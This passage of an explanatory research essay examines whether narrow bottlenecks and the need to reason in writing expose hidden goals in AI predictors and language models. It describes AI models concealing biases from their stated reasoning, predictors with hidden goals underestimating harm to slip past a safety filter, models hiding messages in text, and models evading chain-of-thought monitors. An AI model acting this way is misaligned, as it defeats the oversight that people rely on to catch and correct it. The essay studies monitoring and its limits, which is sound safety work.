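# Whether limiting a bottleneck's capacity forces goal-relevant computation into legible form

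## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some machine-learning systems reach their answers in two stages. The first stage takes a case, such as a loan application, and fills in a short list of intermediate facts with plain names, such as "steady income: yes" and "missed payments: no". The second stage works out the answer using only that list. People can read the list too, so they can see more of how the system works than they could with an ordinary neural network. Suppose training has given such a system an aim its designers never chose. If the list is short enough, does that aim have to show up in it?

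The hope behind that question comes from language models. They write out their reasoning on hard problems because a single pass through the network can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, and as a side effect, people can inspect the writing. A designer who limits how much information can pass through a few named variables would be trying to get the same benefit deliberately.

### Forecasts that look honest

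A *predictor* is a trained system that maps an input (a case) to a forecast, label or answer. A *hidden goal* is an objective that systematically shifts a predictor's outputs, and that its designers did not specify and do not see stated. Hidden goals are hard to catch because a shifted forecast looks like an unshifted one. For example, a loan applicant might have a 70% chance of repaying, which a predictor with a hidden goal raises to 78%. A default would not show that the forecast was wrong, since 22 in every 100 such applicants would default even if 78% were accurate. An auditor would need about 130 borrowers with the same inflated forecast before the gap between 78% and 70% exceeded two standard errors, and would first have to think of sorting borrowers by the attribute that the goal concerns.

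Language models acting as loan officers show shifts of this kind. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and compared the decisions. Across 2,500 applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion shifted the approval rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one such pair, the applicants had identical finances, but in its reasoning the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for the applicant it rejected and a minor one for the applicant it approved.

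Arcuschin and colleagues call this an unverbalized bias, meaning a factor that has a statistically significant effect on decisions but is rarely cited in the stated reasoning (in their tests, in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped). They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. They observed only inputs and outputs, which can't show whether the shift comes from something like an objective or just from a correlation in the training text.

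The stakes are higher when people use forecasts to decide what an AI system may do. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that can estimate the probability that a candidate action will cause harm, with surrounding code that blocks the action when the estimate is too high. A predictor with a hidden goal could defeat this safeguard by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They attribute this danger to "implicit agency", which is goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and that may not be detectable in the system's stated outputs. They argue that ordinary training could well produce it, because imitating human text plausibly passes on human drives, and rewarding answers for evaluators' reactions selects for answers that steer people. An honest predictor, in their sense, can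 be wrong, but the effects of its answers play no part in determining them.

### Bottlenecks and inspectors

A *bottleneck* is a set of intermediate variables that everything affecting the output is designed to pass through. An *inspected variable* is a bottleneck variable that has a stated meaning and a value that an *inspector*, either a person or another model, can read. A *side channel* is any route from input to output that goes around the inspected variables. A design with a side channel does not have a real bottleneck.

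The most familiar candidate for a bottleneck is the *chain of thought*, the text that a language model writes before its answer and reads back as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe how an automated monitor can read this text and flag signs of intended misbehaviour. They argue that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text at some point. This does not guarantee that anyone can understand the text, they add, because a model could in principle give its words meanings that no reader can decode. They attribute the readability of current chains of thought to a tendency that models learn from human writing.

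That habit is unreliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested frontier models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Results like these are a reason to look for readability that comes from a system's structure.

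The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose can answer a question through explicit true-or-false statements in natural language. A component called the Explainer suggests statements relevant to the question, the predictor assigns each a probability, and those probabilities feed into the final answer. But the predictor can also answer directly, without using any statements. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network's internal representations could hold beliefs that no statement expresses.

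### A loan predictor with eight variables

A much smaller system makes the question easier to handle. A lender wants to forecast whether applicants will repay. The first stage of its predictor reads the whole application, which includes the applicant's name, employer, address and bank statements and takes many thousands of bits to store. It then sets eight yes/no variables:

- steady income
- low existing debt
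- no missed payments in two years
- savings that would cover three months of instalments
- a loan smaller than half a year's pay
- three years at the same address
- an existing account with the lender
- a guarantor

The second stage turns those eight values into a probability of repayment. It has no other access to the application.

We assume that the eight variables are independent and that each is "yes" for half of all applicants. Real applicants are not like this (people with steady incomes tend to have savings), but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple and means the bottleneck has no spare capacity. The predictor's hidden goal is to favour applicants who work for one particular company. The lender never asked for that, and none of the eight variable names refers to an employer.

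### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

How small is this bottleneck? Information theory supplies the unit. Learning that an outcome of probability $p$ has occurred gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, so rare outcomes give more than common ones. *Entropy* is the average over all the outcomes of a variable, each weighted by its probability, as Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, define it:

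$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

"Steady income" is equally likely to be yes or no, so each outcome gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and the entropy is 1 bit. If only one applicant in four had a steady income, the entropy would be $\tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac34 \times 0.415 \approx 0.81$ bits. The variable would still have two possible values, but it would be easier to guess in advance, because "no" would be right three times in four.

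*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

Here $H(A \mid B)$ is the average entropy that remains in $A$ once $B$ is known. Suppose three quarters of applicants with a steady income repay, against one quarter of those without, and half of all applicants repay. Before income is known, the uncertainty about repayment is 1 bit. Once it is known, the odds are three to one for or against repayment, and the remaining uncertainty is the 0.81 bits just calculated. The mutual information between steady income and repayment is therefore about 0.19 bits. Income provides as much information about repayment as repayment does about income. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. It is zero only when the two are independent, so unlike a correlation coefficient, it detects any statistical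 dependence. This matters when nobody knows in advance what form a hidden signal would take.

*Capacity* is the largest number of bits that a bottleneck can carry per case. Claude Shannon noted in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that a device with two stable positions can store one bit, and that $N$ such devices can store $N$ bits because together they have $2^N$ possible states. The lender's eight variables have $2^8 = 256$ possible combinations, so the bottleneck carries at most 8 bits per applicant. If the second stage follows a fixed rule, the predictor can issue at most 256 different forecasts, and two applicants with the same eight values must get the same forecast.

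A bottleneck's capacity is the most information it can carry, and it may carry less. Pinkard and Waller compare a binary digit to a one-litre bottle, which can also hold half a litre. If two of the eight binary variables always agreed, the bottleneck would carry at most 7 bits. Capacity also depends on how much each variable can hold, not only on how many variables there are. If each of the eight held a 16-bit number, such as a finely graded score for steadiness of income, the capacity would be 128 bits with the same eight names.

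### What the second stage cannot recover

One theorem connects the bottleneck to the forecast. Write $X$ for the application, $Z$ for the eight values and $Y$ for the forecast. The *data processing inequality* holds that if $X$ influences $Y$ only through $Z$, then

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

A later step cannot recover information about the input that an earlier step dropped. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introductory text, explains that if someone uses one variable to predict another, processing the first can only reduce their predictive power.

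The proof splits the information that $Z$ and $Y$ together give about $X$ in two ways. It equals what $Z$ gives plus whatever $Y$ adds once $Z$ is known, and it also equals what $Y$ gives plus whatever $Z$ adds once $Y$ is known. The second stage has only $Z$ to work from, so $Y$ adds nothing once $Z$ is known, and the first sum is $I(X;Z)$. The second sum is $I(X;Y)$ plus a term that cannot be negative. The two sums are equal, so $I(X;Y)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Z)$.

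The same inequality holds for any single fact in the application. Let $E$ stand for whether the applicant works for the favoured company. The forecast can carry no more information about $E$ than the eight values do, however powerful the second stage is. Both inequalities depend on there being no side channels. If the second stage could also see the applicant's postcode, $Y$ might carry information about $X$ that $Z$ does not, and the proof would fail at that step.

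The bits here measure the information that passes through the bottleneck for each applicant, not the length of the goal's description. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier argument for the kind of predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe, uses description length. It argues that a learning method that favours short explanations will tend to avoid hidden agendas, because each extra bit of description halves an explanation's prior probability, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would divide it by 1,024. That penalty applies once, to the rule stored inside the predictor. A capacity limit instead restricts *goal-relevant information*, the facts about each case that a predictor needs to shift its output towards a goal. For the loan predictor, that fact is $E$.

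### Removing, revealing or obscuring the goal

A limit on capacity might affect the preference for the company's staff in any of three ways, with very different consequences for the lender.

The bottleneck might remove the goal from the forecasts. If the first stage sets all eight variables truthfully, and the company's staff are financially no different from other applicants, then the eight values carry no information about $E$, and by the data processing inequality neither does the forecast. A rule that favours the company could still exist in the network's weights, but it would have no information about $E$ to act on.

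The limit might instead reveal the goal. Suppose the designers let training choose which eight facts to use, and one of them turns out to be "works for the favoured company". The preference still skews applicants' forecasts, but the inspector can see it and ask why the employer is included. Models already differ greatly in how much their responses reveal. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related attribute in 6% of its baseline responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%.

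The danger is that the limit could *obscure* the goal by forcing it into a form that nobody can read. The first stage might set "steady income" to "yes" for everyone at the favoured company, whatever their pay. Or it might mark them with an unusual combination of answers, each unremarkable by itself. The inspector would see eight ordinary answers followed by a forecast that fits them.

Mutual information separates the first outcome from the other two, because $I(E;Z)$ is zero if the bottleneck has removed the goal-relevant information and positive if it has not. It does not distinguish a revealed goal from an obscured one, because it depends only on probabilities. Shannon, who defined the measure, called the "semantic aspects of communication" irrelevant to the engineering problem. If we rename the variable "works for the favoured company" to "steady income" and keep its value for every applicant,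 the mutual information stays the same, but the inspector can no longer read the goal off the list.

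## Why hard tasks force a language model to reason in writing

A language model's chain of thought is also a bottleneck, but unlike the loan predictor's, it wasn't designed as one. How much of the model's computation it exposes depends on whether the model has to write to solve the task, and on whether its words mean what they appear to mean.

### Information moves up the stack and not back down

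Nearly all frontier language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The numbers pass through a fixed number of layers, each of which recalculates them. In each layer, an operation called *attention* lets each position draw on the numbers at earlier positions. One run through all the layers, which produces the next token, is called a *forward pass*.

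Information can therefore move up the stack, and from earlier positions in the text to later ones, but it can't move back down. Suppose a network has 50 layers, and layer 40 produces a result that needs another 30 layers of processing. Only ten layers remain, and the model can return the result to layer 1 only by writing a token, which it adds to the text and processes from the bottom layer on the next pass. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues argue that a calculation with more sequential steps than the stack can hold must go through the text.

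A puzzle from Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, shows what "in sequence" means here. It starts with 3 and repeats the same step three times: multiply by 83, add 15, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The results are 70, then 5, then 42. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra helpers wouldn't speed things up, as they would if the job were to add up a thousand numbers and each helper could take a share. A transformer is very good at work that can be divided this way, but there is a fixed limit on how much it can do in sequence before it writes something down. If it writes down "70", it can begin the next multiplication with all its layers available again.

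### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in text. One is *necessity*, meaning that it can't do the task otherwise. The other is *propensity*, meaning that it could do the task without writing but tends to write anyway. The distinction matters most when a model might conceal its reasoning. Training can remove a habit of writing, and a model might suppress the habit if it detects a monitor, but neither can remove writing that the task requires.

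Many tasks don't require a model to reason in writing. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limited three models to 32 tokens per answer on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, and they still scored between 68% and 95%. Thirty-two tokens allow up to 32 forward passes, so this is not a strict single-pass test, but the limit leaves little room for written reasoning. The biased loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues found probably didn't require it either, since a model doesn't need a long calculation to favour an applicant because of one sentence.

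Even on a hard task, a model only has to write out the hard part of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part happens in the *activations*, the numbers inside the network. For example, a model might need three pages to work through a company's accounts but only a single pass through the network to decide which company to favor.

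Korbak and colleagues use "externalized reasoning property" to mean that a model must write out its reasoning on hard tasks and that people can read what it writes. The need to write follows from the architecture, and researchers can quantify it, but readability depends on training.

### Measuring depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can do without writing. It borrows its measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Counting layers would be the more obvious method, but a layer isn't a standard amount of work, and engineers disagree about what counts as one.

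We can model a network as a *circuit* of gates, each of which does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to a single number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that can work at the same time don't add to each other's depth. Adding four numbers takes depth 2, because two gates can each add a pair at the same time and a third then adds the two totals. Adding $n$ numbers takes depth $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

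Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \text{Length}(P)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, $C$ is any circuit that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit.

The minimum is there because work that looks sequential sometimes has a shortcut. In the puzzle with 83 and 15, three rounds have the same effect as one round with different numbers: multiply by 69, add 29, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. Starting from 3, that gives 236, and the remainder is 42, as before. A model that had learned this shortcut would never need to produce the intermediate results 70 and 5. Not every long calculation has such a shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions under uncertainty, which shallow circuits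 cannot solve in general if some widely believed conjectures are true.

The size of the circuit must also grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a circuit, and a network that did a lot of sequential work could look shallow.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually hopeless, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

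- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight, then applies a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. That is depth 2.
- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (depth 1), adds the four products (depth 2) and applies the same function (depth 1), making 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (depth 1) and adds the products (depth 2), making 3.

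The total depth is 9. If both hidden layers had eight units instead of four, each of the two sums would take one more step, and the depth would rise to 11. Adding another hidden layer of four units instead would increase the depth by 4. Adding layers therefore increases depth more than widening them does.

### Stopping the count at readable text

A long calculation is less worrying if it keeps passing through text that people can read. So Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark some points in the circuit as interpretable. They search back along the wires from each one, stopping whenever they reach another interpretable point. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth they find between such points. If the tokens in a standard transformer are marked as interpretable, this is the depth of one forward pass, no matter how much text the model writes.

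They calculated upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of models that Google has released publicly, at the longest text each model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest of these models has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The length of the text barely affects the bound. For the smallest model, the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, and the second term is only 120 even at the maximum of 32,768 tokens.

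The figure of 4,490 is a number of elementary operations, such as one addition, not the number of thoughts the model can have before it must write something. A single layer of the smallest model uses about 170 of these operations. The figure is also an upper limit, and the calculation doesn't show how much of that depth a trained model uses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that produces such bounds in seconds, though it overestimates the hand-calculated figures by about 28%. They used it on a mixture-of-experts transformer, in which each token passes through only some of the network's weights. The bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they suggest that such designs are probably shallower. The comparison is rough because the mixture-of-experts network had 28 layers and the Gemma model 48, but the mixture-of-experts bound is also lower per layer.

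### How other architectures would change the count

The formal version is most useful for comparing designs that nobody has yet built at scale. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque serial depth grows with the number of layers $L$, the number of tokens $T$ and the width $D$ (how many numbers represent each token). The last column below shows the result for $L = 50$, $T = 131{,}072$ and $D = 4{,}096$, with 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, ignoring constant factors.

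| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ | about 1.6 million |
| Latent chain of thought | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ | 1.45 million |
| Persistent opaque memory | no bound in $L$, $T$ and $D$ | none |

A recurrent network passes its internal state from each token to the next, so the unreadable path can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. Its length grows in proportion to $T$, while a transformer's grows with the logarithm of $T$. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its activations back into the first layer without turning them into a token, so each of the $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps adds another full pass through the layers to the unreadable path. If a model can also store activations in a memory that lasts from one query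 to the next, the path's length has no fixed limit.

Text diffusion models draft a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly. If people can read every draft, the opaque serial depth is that of one revision. But two successive drafts might contain "The answer is 8" and "The answer is 7", and a reader would see that the model had changed its answer but not why. Opaque serial depth measures how much serial computation happens between readable points, but not how well those points explain that computation or how many bits pass through them.

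### Which text counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points someone has marked as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that this involves judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter rule that a developer could apply before training begins. Under this rule, a point counts as interpretable only if its meanings come from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate human-made material. The point's outputs must be tokens from the vocabulary that the model learned then, and developers must not have modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data.

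For a standard transformer, they estimate the resulting depth as

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width, and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes $52 + 17 + 17 = 86$ steps, and the total is 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 steps. Doubling the number of layers adds 5,160. If the same model fed its activations back into itself a thousand times before writing a word, the total would be over five million.

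Sheffield and colleagues report that no openly available model with a written chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have instead added sequential computation by letting models write for longer. The gap in depth between existing transformers and latent reasoning is so wide that small disagreements about the formula don't affect it. However, the two definitions give different absolute figures. With the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, the Redwood formula gives about 2,000, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound, partly because a single Redwood gate can do more. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the depth of a secret architecture as a multiple of a known architecture's depth.

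The two groups also disagree about some designs. In one, the model feeds back its whole probability distribution over possible next tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call this interpretable, since it consists of familiar tokens and training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, since pre-training never included blends of many tokens as input. Under their rule, each such step lengthens the unreadable path.

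Their rule has a drawback, which they acknowledge. If later training turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth score would stay the same, because the tokens would still have come from pre-training. The score measures how much room an architecture leaves for unwritten reasoning, so someone still has to check the written reasoning.

### Why the writing is in plain language

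A transformer could use the word "bread" to store the number 70, and the calculation would work just as well. But a model tends to use plain language because it first learns to predict human text, which rewards using words as humans use them. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency a *natural-language prior*. When the model later learns to solve problems in writing, it starts from ordinary English or another human language, and nothing immediately pushes it away from that language.

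Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that we should expect an intermediate step to be readable if training directly optimised it to imitate human text or to look good to human judges, and if other training pressures on it were weak. A chatbot trained only on human text and human ratings meets both conditions, while ordinary activations do not meet the first.

Reasoning models fall in between. Developers train them by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards correct final answers and so also pushes the chain of thought to be useful to the model, whether or not anyone else can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still weak compared with pre-training, but could outweigh it if developers greatly increased reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues note that in earlier research, language models trained on outcomes alone drifted away from legible English.

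Researchers can test directly for hidden information in a model's reasoning by replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps the human meaning, then checking whether the model still gets the answer. If the word "bread" was storing the number 70, rewording the sentence would probably destroy that information. Accuracy can also drop because the model may be unused to the new style, so researchers first give it a little training on the paraphrases.

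Transformers can also, in principle, hide a message in text that looks normal, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough training aimed at this would succeed.

### Testing whether necessity exposes a model

If the argument is right, models should be able to hide an influence on their answer when acting on it is easy, but struggle to hide it when acting on it takes work. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini models in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*. They gave the models hard multiple-choice science questions and planted a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. As Dhoot and Hao describe the design, a simple hint stated the wrong letter in the data surrounding the question, while a complex hint gave a rule the model had to use to calculate the letter. A third set had no hint, to show how often models chose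 the wrong letter anyway.

The models followed simple hints at rates well above that baseline, often without mentioning them. They followed complex hints at close to the baseline rate, and when they did follow one, they worked it out openly in the chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues also looked for prompts that would let a model evade the monitor while performing well on a task that needed a chain of thought. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the models struggled to do this.

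Dhoot and Hao repeated the hint experiment in 2026 on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used 60 questions per model and kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so that a wrong answer was more likely to reflect the hint than ignorance. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter roughly halved how often the model chose the answer that the complex hint pointed to.

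With simple hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than expected from the baseline. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, or three questions in 60.

This fits the necessity argument, but it could also have a more ordinary explanation. A model may ignore a complex hint because decoding it takes extra work, or because it can't decode it. Dhoot and Hao say that their experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a reluctance to reason unfaithfully. If models rarely act on complex hints, the experiment also yields few cases for testing whether they would disclose using them.

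To separate ability from behaviour, Dhoot and Hao ran a second experiment. They wrote five kinds of complex hint at three levels of difficulty and measured how much better each model decoded them with a chain of thought than when it had to answer at once. Nearly every model decoded nearly everything with a chain of thought, but the results without one depended heavily on the model. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything, while most of the others couldn't. The open models gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B could decode almost nothing without a chain of thought. The difficulty level within each kind of hint made surprisingly little difference.

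So whether a task forces a model to write depends on the model as well as the task, and a safety argument that holds for one model may fail for its successor. The experiment also showed how much current monitoring relies on models' habit of writing out their reasoning. Models usually wrote out the working even when they could have decoded the hint silently. For every combination of model and hint, they concealed the hint's influence in at most 30% of the cases where they followed it, though nobody had asked them to hide anything. Dhoot and Hao suspect that this openness comes from later training and could vanish if developers optimised models against monitors.

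### How much models can do without writing

The necessity argument offers less protection as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Researchers express this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the hardest problems a model can solve. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates such horizons for frontier models working without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute used a similar measure in the testing behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best result from earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems were.

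A model can also improve at this without a deeper network by making better use of the depth it has, for instance by learning shortcuts like the one that turns three rounds of the remainder puzzle into one. Some developers train models to do in a single pass what previously took several written steps. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this doesn't change their depth score, because the network has no more layers than before. The model gets closer to the limit set by its depth, but the score doesn't measure that.

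Models can also get extra computation from tokens that carry no information. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives evidence that frontier models can already do consequential computation that leaves no interpretable trace in their output, including by using such filler tokens. The experiments used artificial tasks and don't show that a model could hide real misbehaviour from a monitor this way.

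Filler tokens can help a model with work that splits into parts, because they give the network more positions at which to work in parallel. They add no layers, though, so the necessity argument still holds for truly sequential work, which needs tokens with content. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives mathematical limits on what a transformer can do in one pass and concludes that computation without content doesn't lift them. Training a model to internalise its chain of thought doesn't lift them either, since the model still answers in one pass.

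A change of architecture can raise the ceiling. A *looped transformer* sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as less drastic than latent reasoning, because two loops of 60 layers are about as deep as one ordinary stack of 120. But developers could keep adding loops, and even doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the pace of ordinary transformers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an industry document, warns that technical and commercial pressures could make models' reasoning no longer visible.

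### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that monitorability had decreased. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card, a technical document released with the model, calls the decrease "substantial". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decrease appeared at most output lengths.

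Astra also has far more control over its reasoning text. OpenAI told models to alter their chain of thought and counted how often they complied. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no chain of thought and only issued commands to its tools.

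Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's broader alignment tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the necessity argument still holds for Astra, but for a smaller range of tasks, which may no longer include those that take a good student half an hour.

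The institute's tests suggest that length still makes concealment harder. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but 凤凰网科技 reports that they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests covered only models given explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

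Outsiders don't know why Astra is harder to monitor. Some press reports suggest that it is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's best earlier models were somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They think greater depth may have contributed significantly to the monitoring difficulty, but don't claim to have shown this.

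Other explanations don't require a change in depth. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models that predict text better after pre-training also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Better reasoning without a chain of thought reduces the number of tasks that force a model to write out its reasoning, and better control makes the model less likely to reason openly on the rest. Greater depth could explain the jump from 6 minutes to 40, but it less naturally explains why a model follows instructions about its own wording four times as often.

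OpenAI expects both trends to make models harder to monitor as they become more capable. Redwood Research has asked AI companies to publish externally verified information about how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet calculate that amount for Astra.

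## The same argument for predictors that must answer through named variables

A designer who wants a predictor like the lender's to expose a hidden goal has to show that the goal can't get through the bottleneck unseen. That argument needs five premises:

1. To pursue the goal, the predictor needs information about the case at hand.
2. Everything that affects the output passes through the inspected variables.
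3. The variables have so little capacity that not much fits in them beyond what the task needs.
4. Each variable carries only its stated meaning.
5. An inspector who reads the values can tell that a goal is at work.

If all five hold, a predictor can't shift individual forecasts towards a goal without leaving a readable trace in the list.

### What each premise contributes

A goal depends on the bottleneck only if pursuing it requires information about the applicant. The favoured company's staff can get better forecasts only if the second stage can tell who they are. But a predictor with the goal of increasing lending could have its second stage add five percentage points to every forecast without knowing anything about the applicant. All eight variables would be truthful, and reading them would not reveal the goal. The lender could still detect it by comparing forecasts with repayments across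 all its loans, because the shift is the same for everyone.

If something affects the output without passing through the list, an inspector who reads only the list will miss it. A variable that people can read is not necessarily a bottleneck. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. Researchers found a single neuron in it that tracked how positive the reviewer was, but the network's other neurons affected its output too. The paper also describes a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner whose position on a simplified floor plan is enough to determine how it moves. The contents of a bottleneck must likewise be enough to determine the output.

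Small capacity limits what the second stage can infer from accurate values. A list of a thousand true facts, including the applicant's payday, commute and pension provider, would probably identify the employer without naming it. Small capacity also limits what the first stage can hide in the values. Suppose each variable held a 16-bit score instead of a yes or no. The first stage could put an accurate score in the first 15 bits and use the last one to mark the company's staff. This would change the score by at most one part in 65,536, and no inspector would notice. When a variable has only one bit and the task already uses it, the first stage can mark the staff only by giving up a true answer.

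But a small capacity can't ensure that the values match their stated meanings, because even one bit is enough to mark the company's employees. If the guarantor variable adds little to the accuracy of the forecasts, the first stage could use it to mark them with almost no loss of accuracy. The argument therefore needs a separate premise that the variables keep their stated meanings. Without it, the goal's information would pass through the inspected list in a variable labelled as something else.

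The values can also be accurate and still serve the goal. Suppose the favoured company pays its staff through accounts with the lender. Nearly all of them would then have "an existing account with the lender", and the second stage could give that variable more weight than it deserves. To find the goal, an inspector would have to look at how the second stage uses the values and have some idea of how much an account should count.

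### The Scientist AI Predictor

The closest worked-out proposal is the Scientist AI Predictor of Bengio and colleagues. In their paper, they set out requirements and argue about systems that would meet them, but they do not report on a trained system. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, describes the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case covers one risk, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals.

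The proposal's named variables are *statement-variables*. Each is either true or false, and its name is a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code. For example, "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" can name a variable. "Hello!" isn't true or false, so it can't name one, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" can. Almost anything about the world that someone can put into words has its own variable, whereas the lender has a fixed list.

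A query combines a context $x$, such as a loan application, with a statement $y$, such as "The applicant will repay". The predictor returns a probability, $Q(y \mid x)$. Training pushes this towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from updating broad starting beliefs on the training data.

Much of what people write is false or self-serving, so a processing step first marks each record as either an established fact or a claim somebody made. A page from the Flat Earth Society is recorded as something the society said, not as a fact about the Earth. When the predictor has to account for such a claim, the Explainer must include among the possible explanations that the claim is true. The predictor is therefore trained to judge what is true as well as to predict what people say.

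Bengio and colleagues compare the predictor's direct answers to fast, intuitive thought. On the slower route, which uses the Explainer's statements, the predictor samples whether each statement is true, works out the answer on that basis, and averages over many samples:

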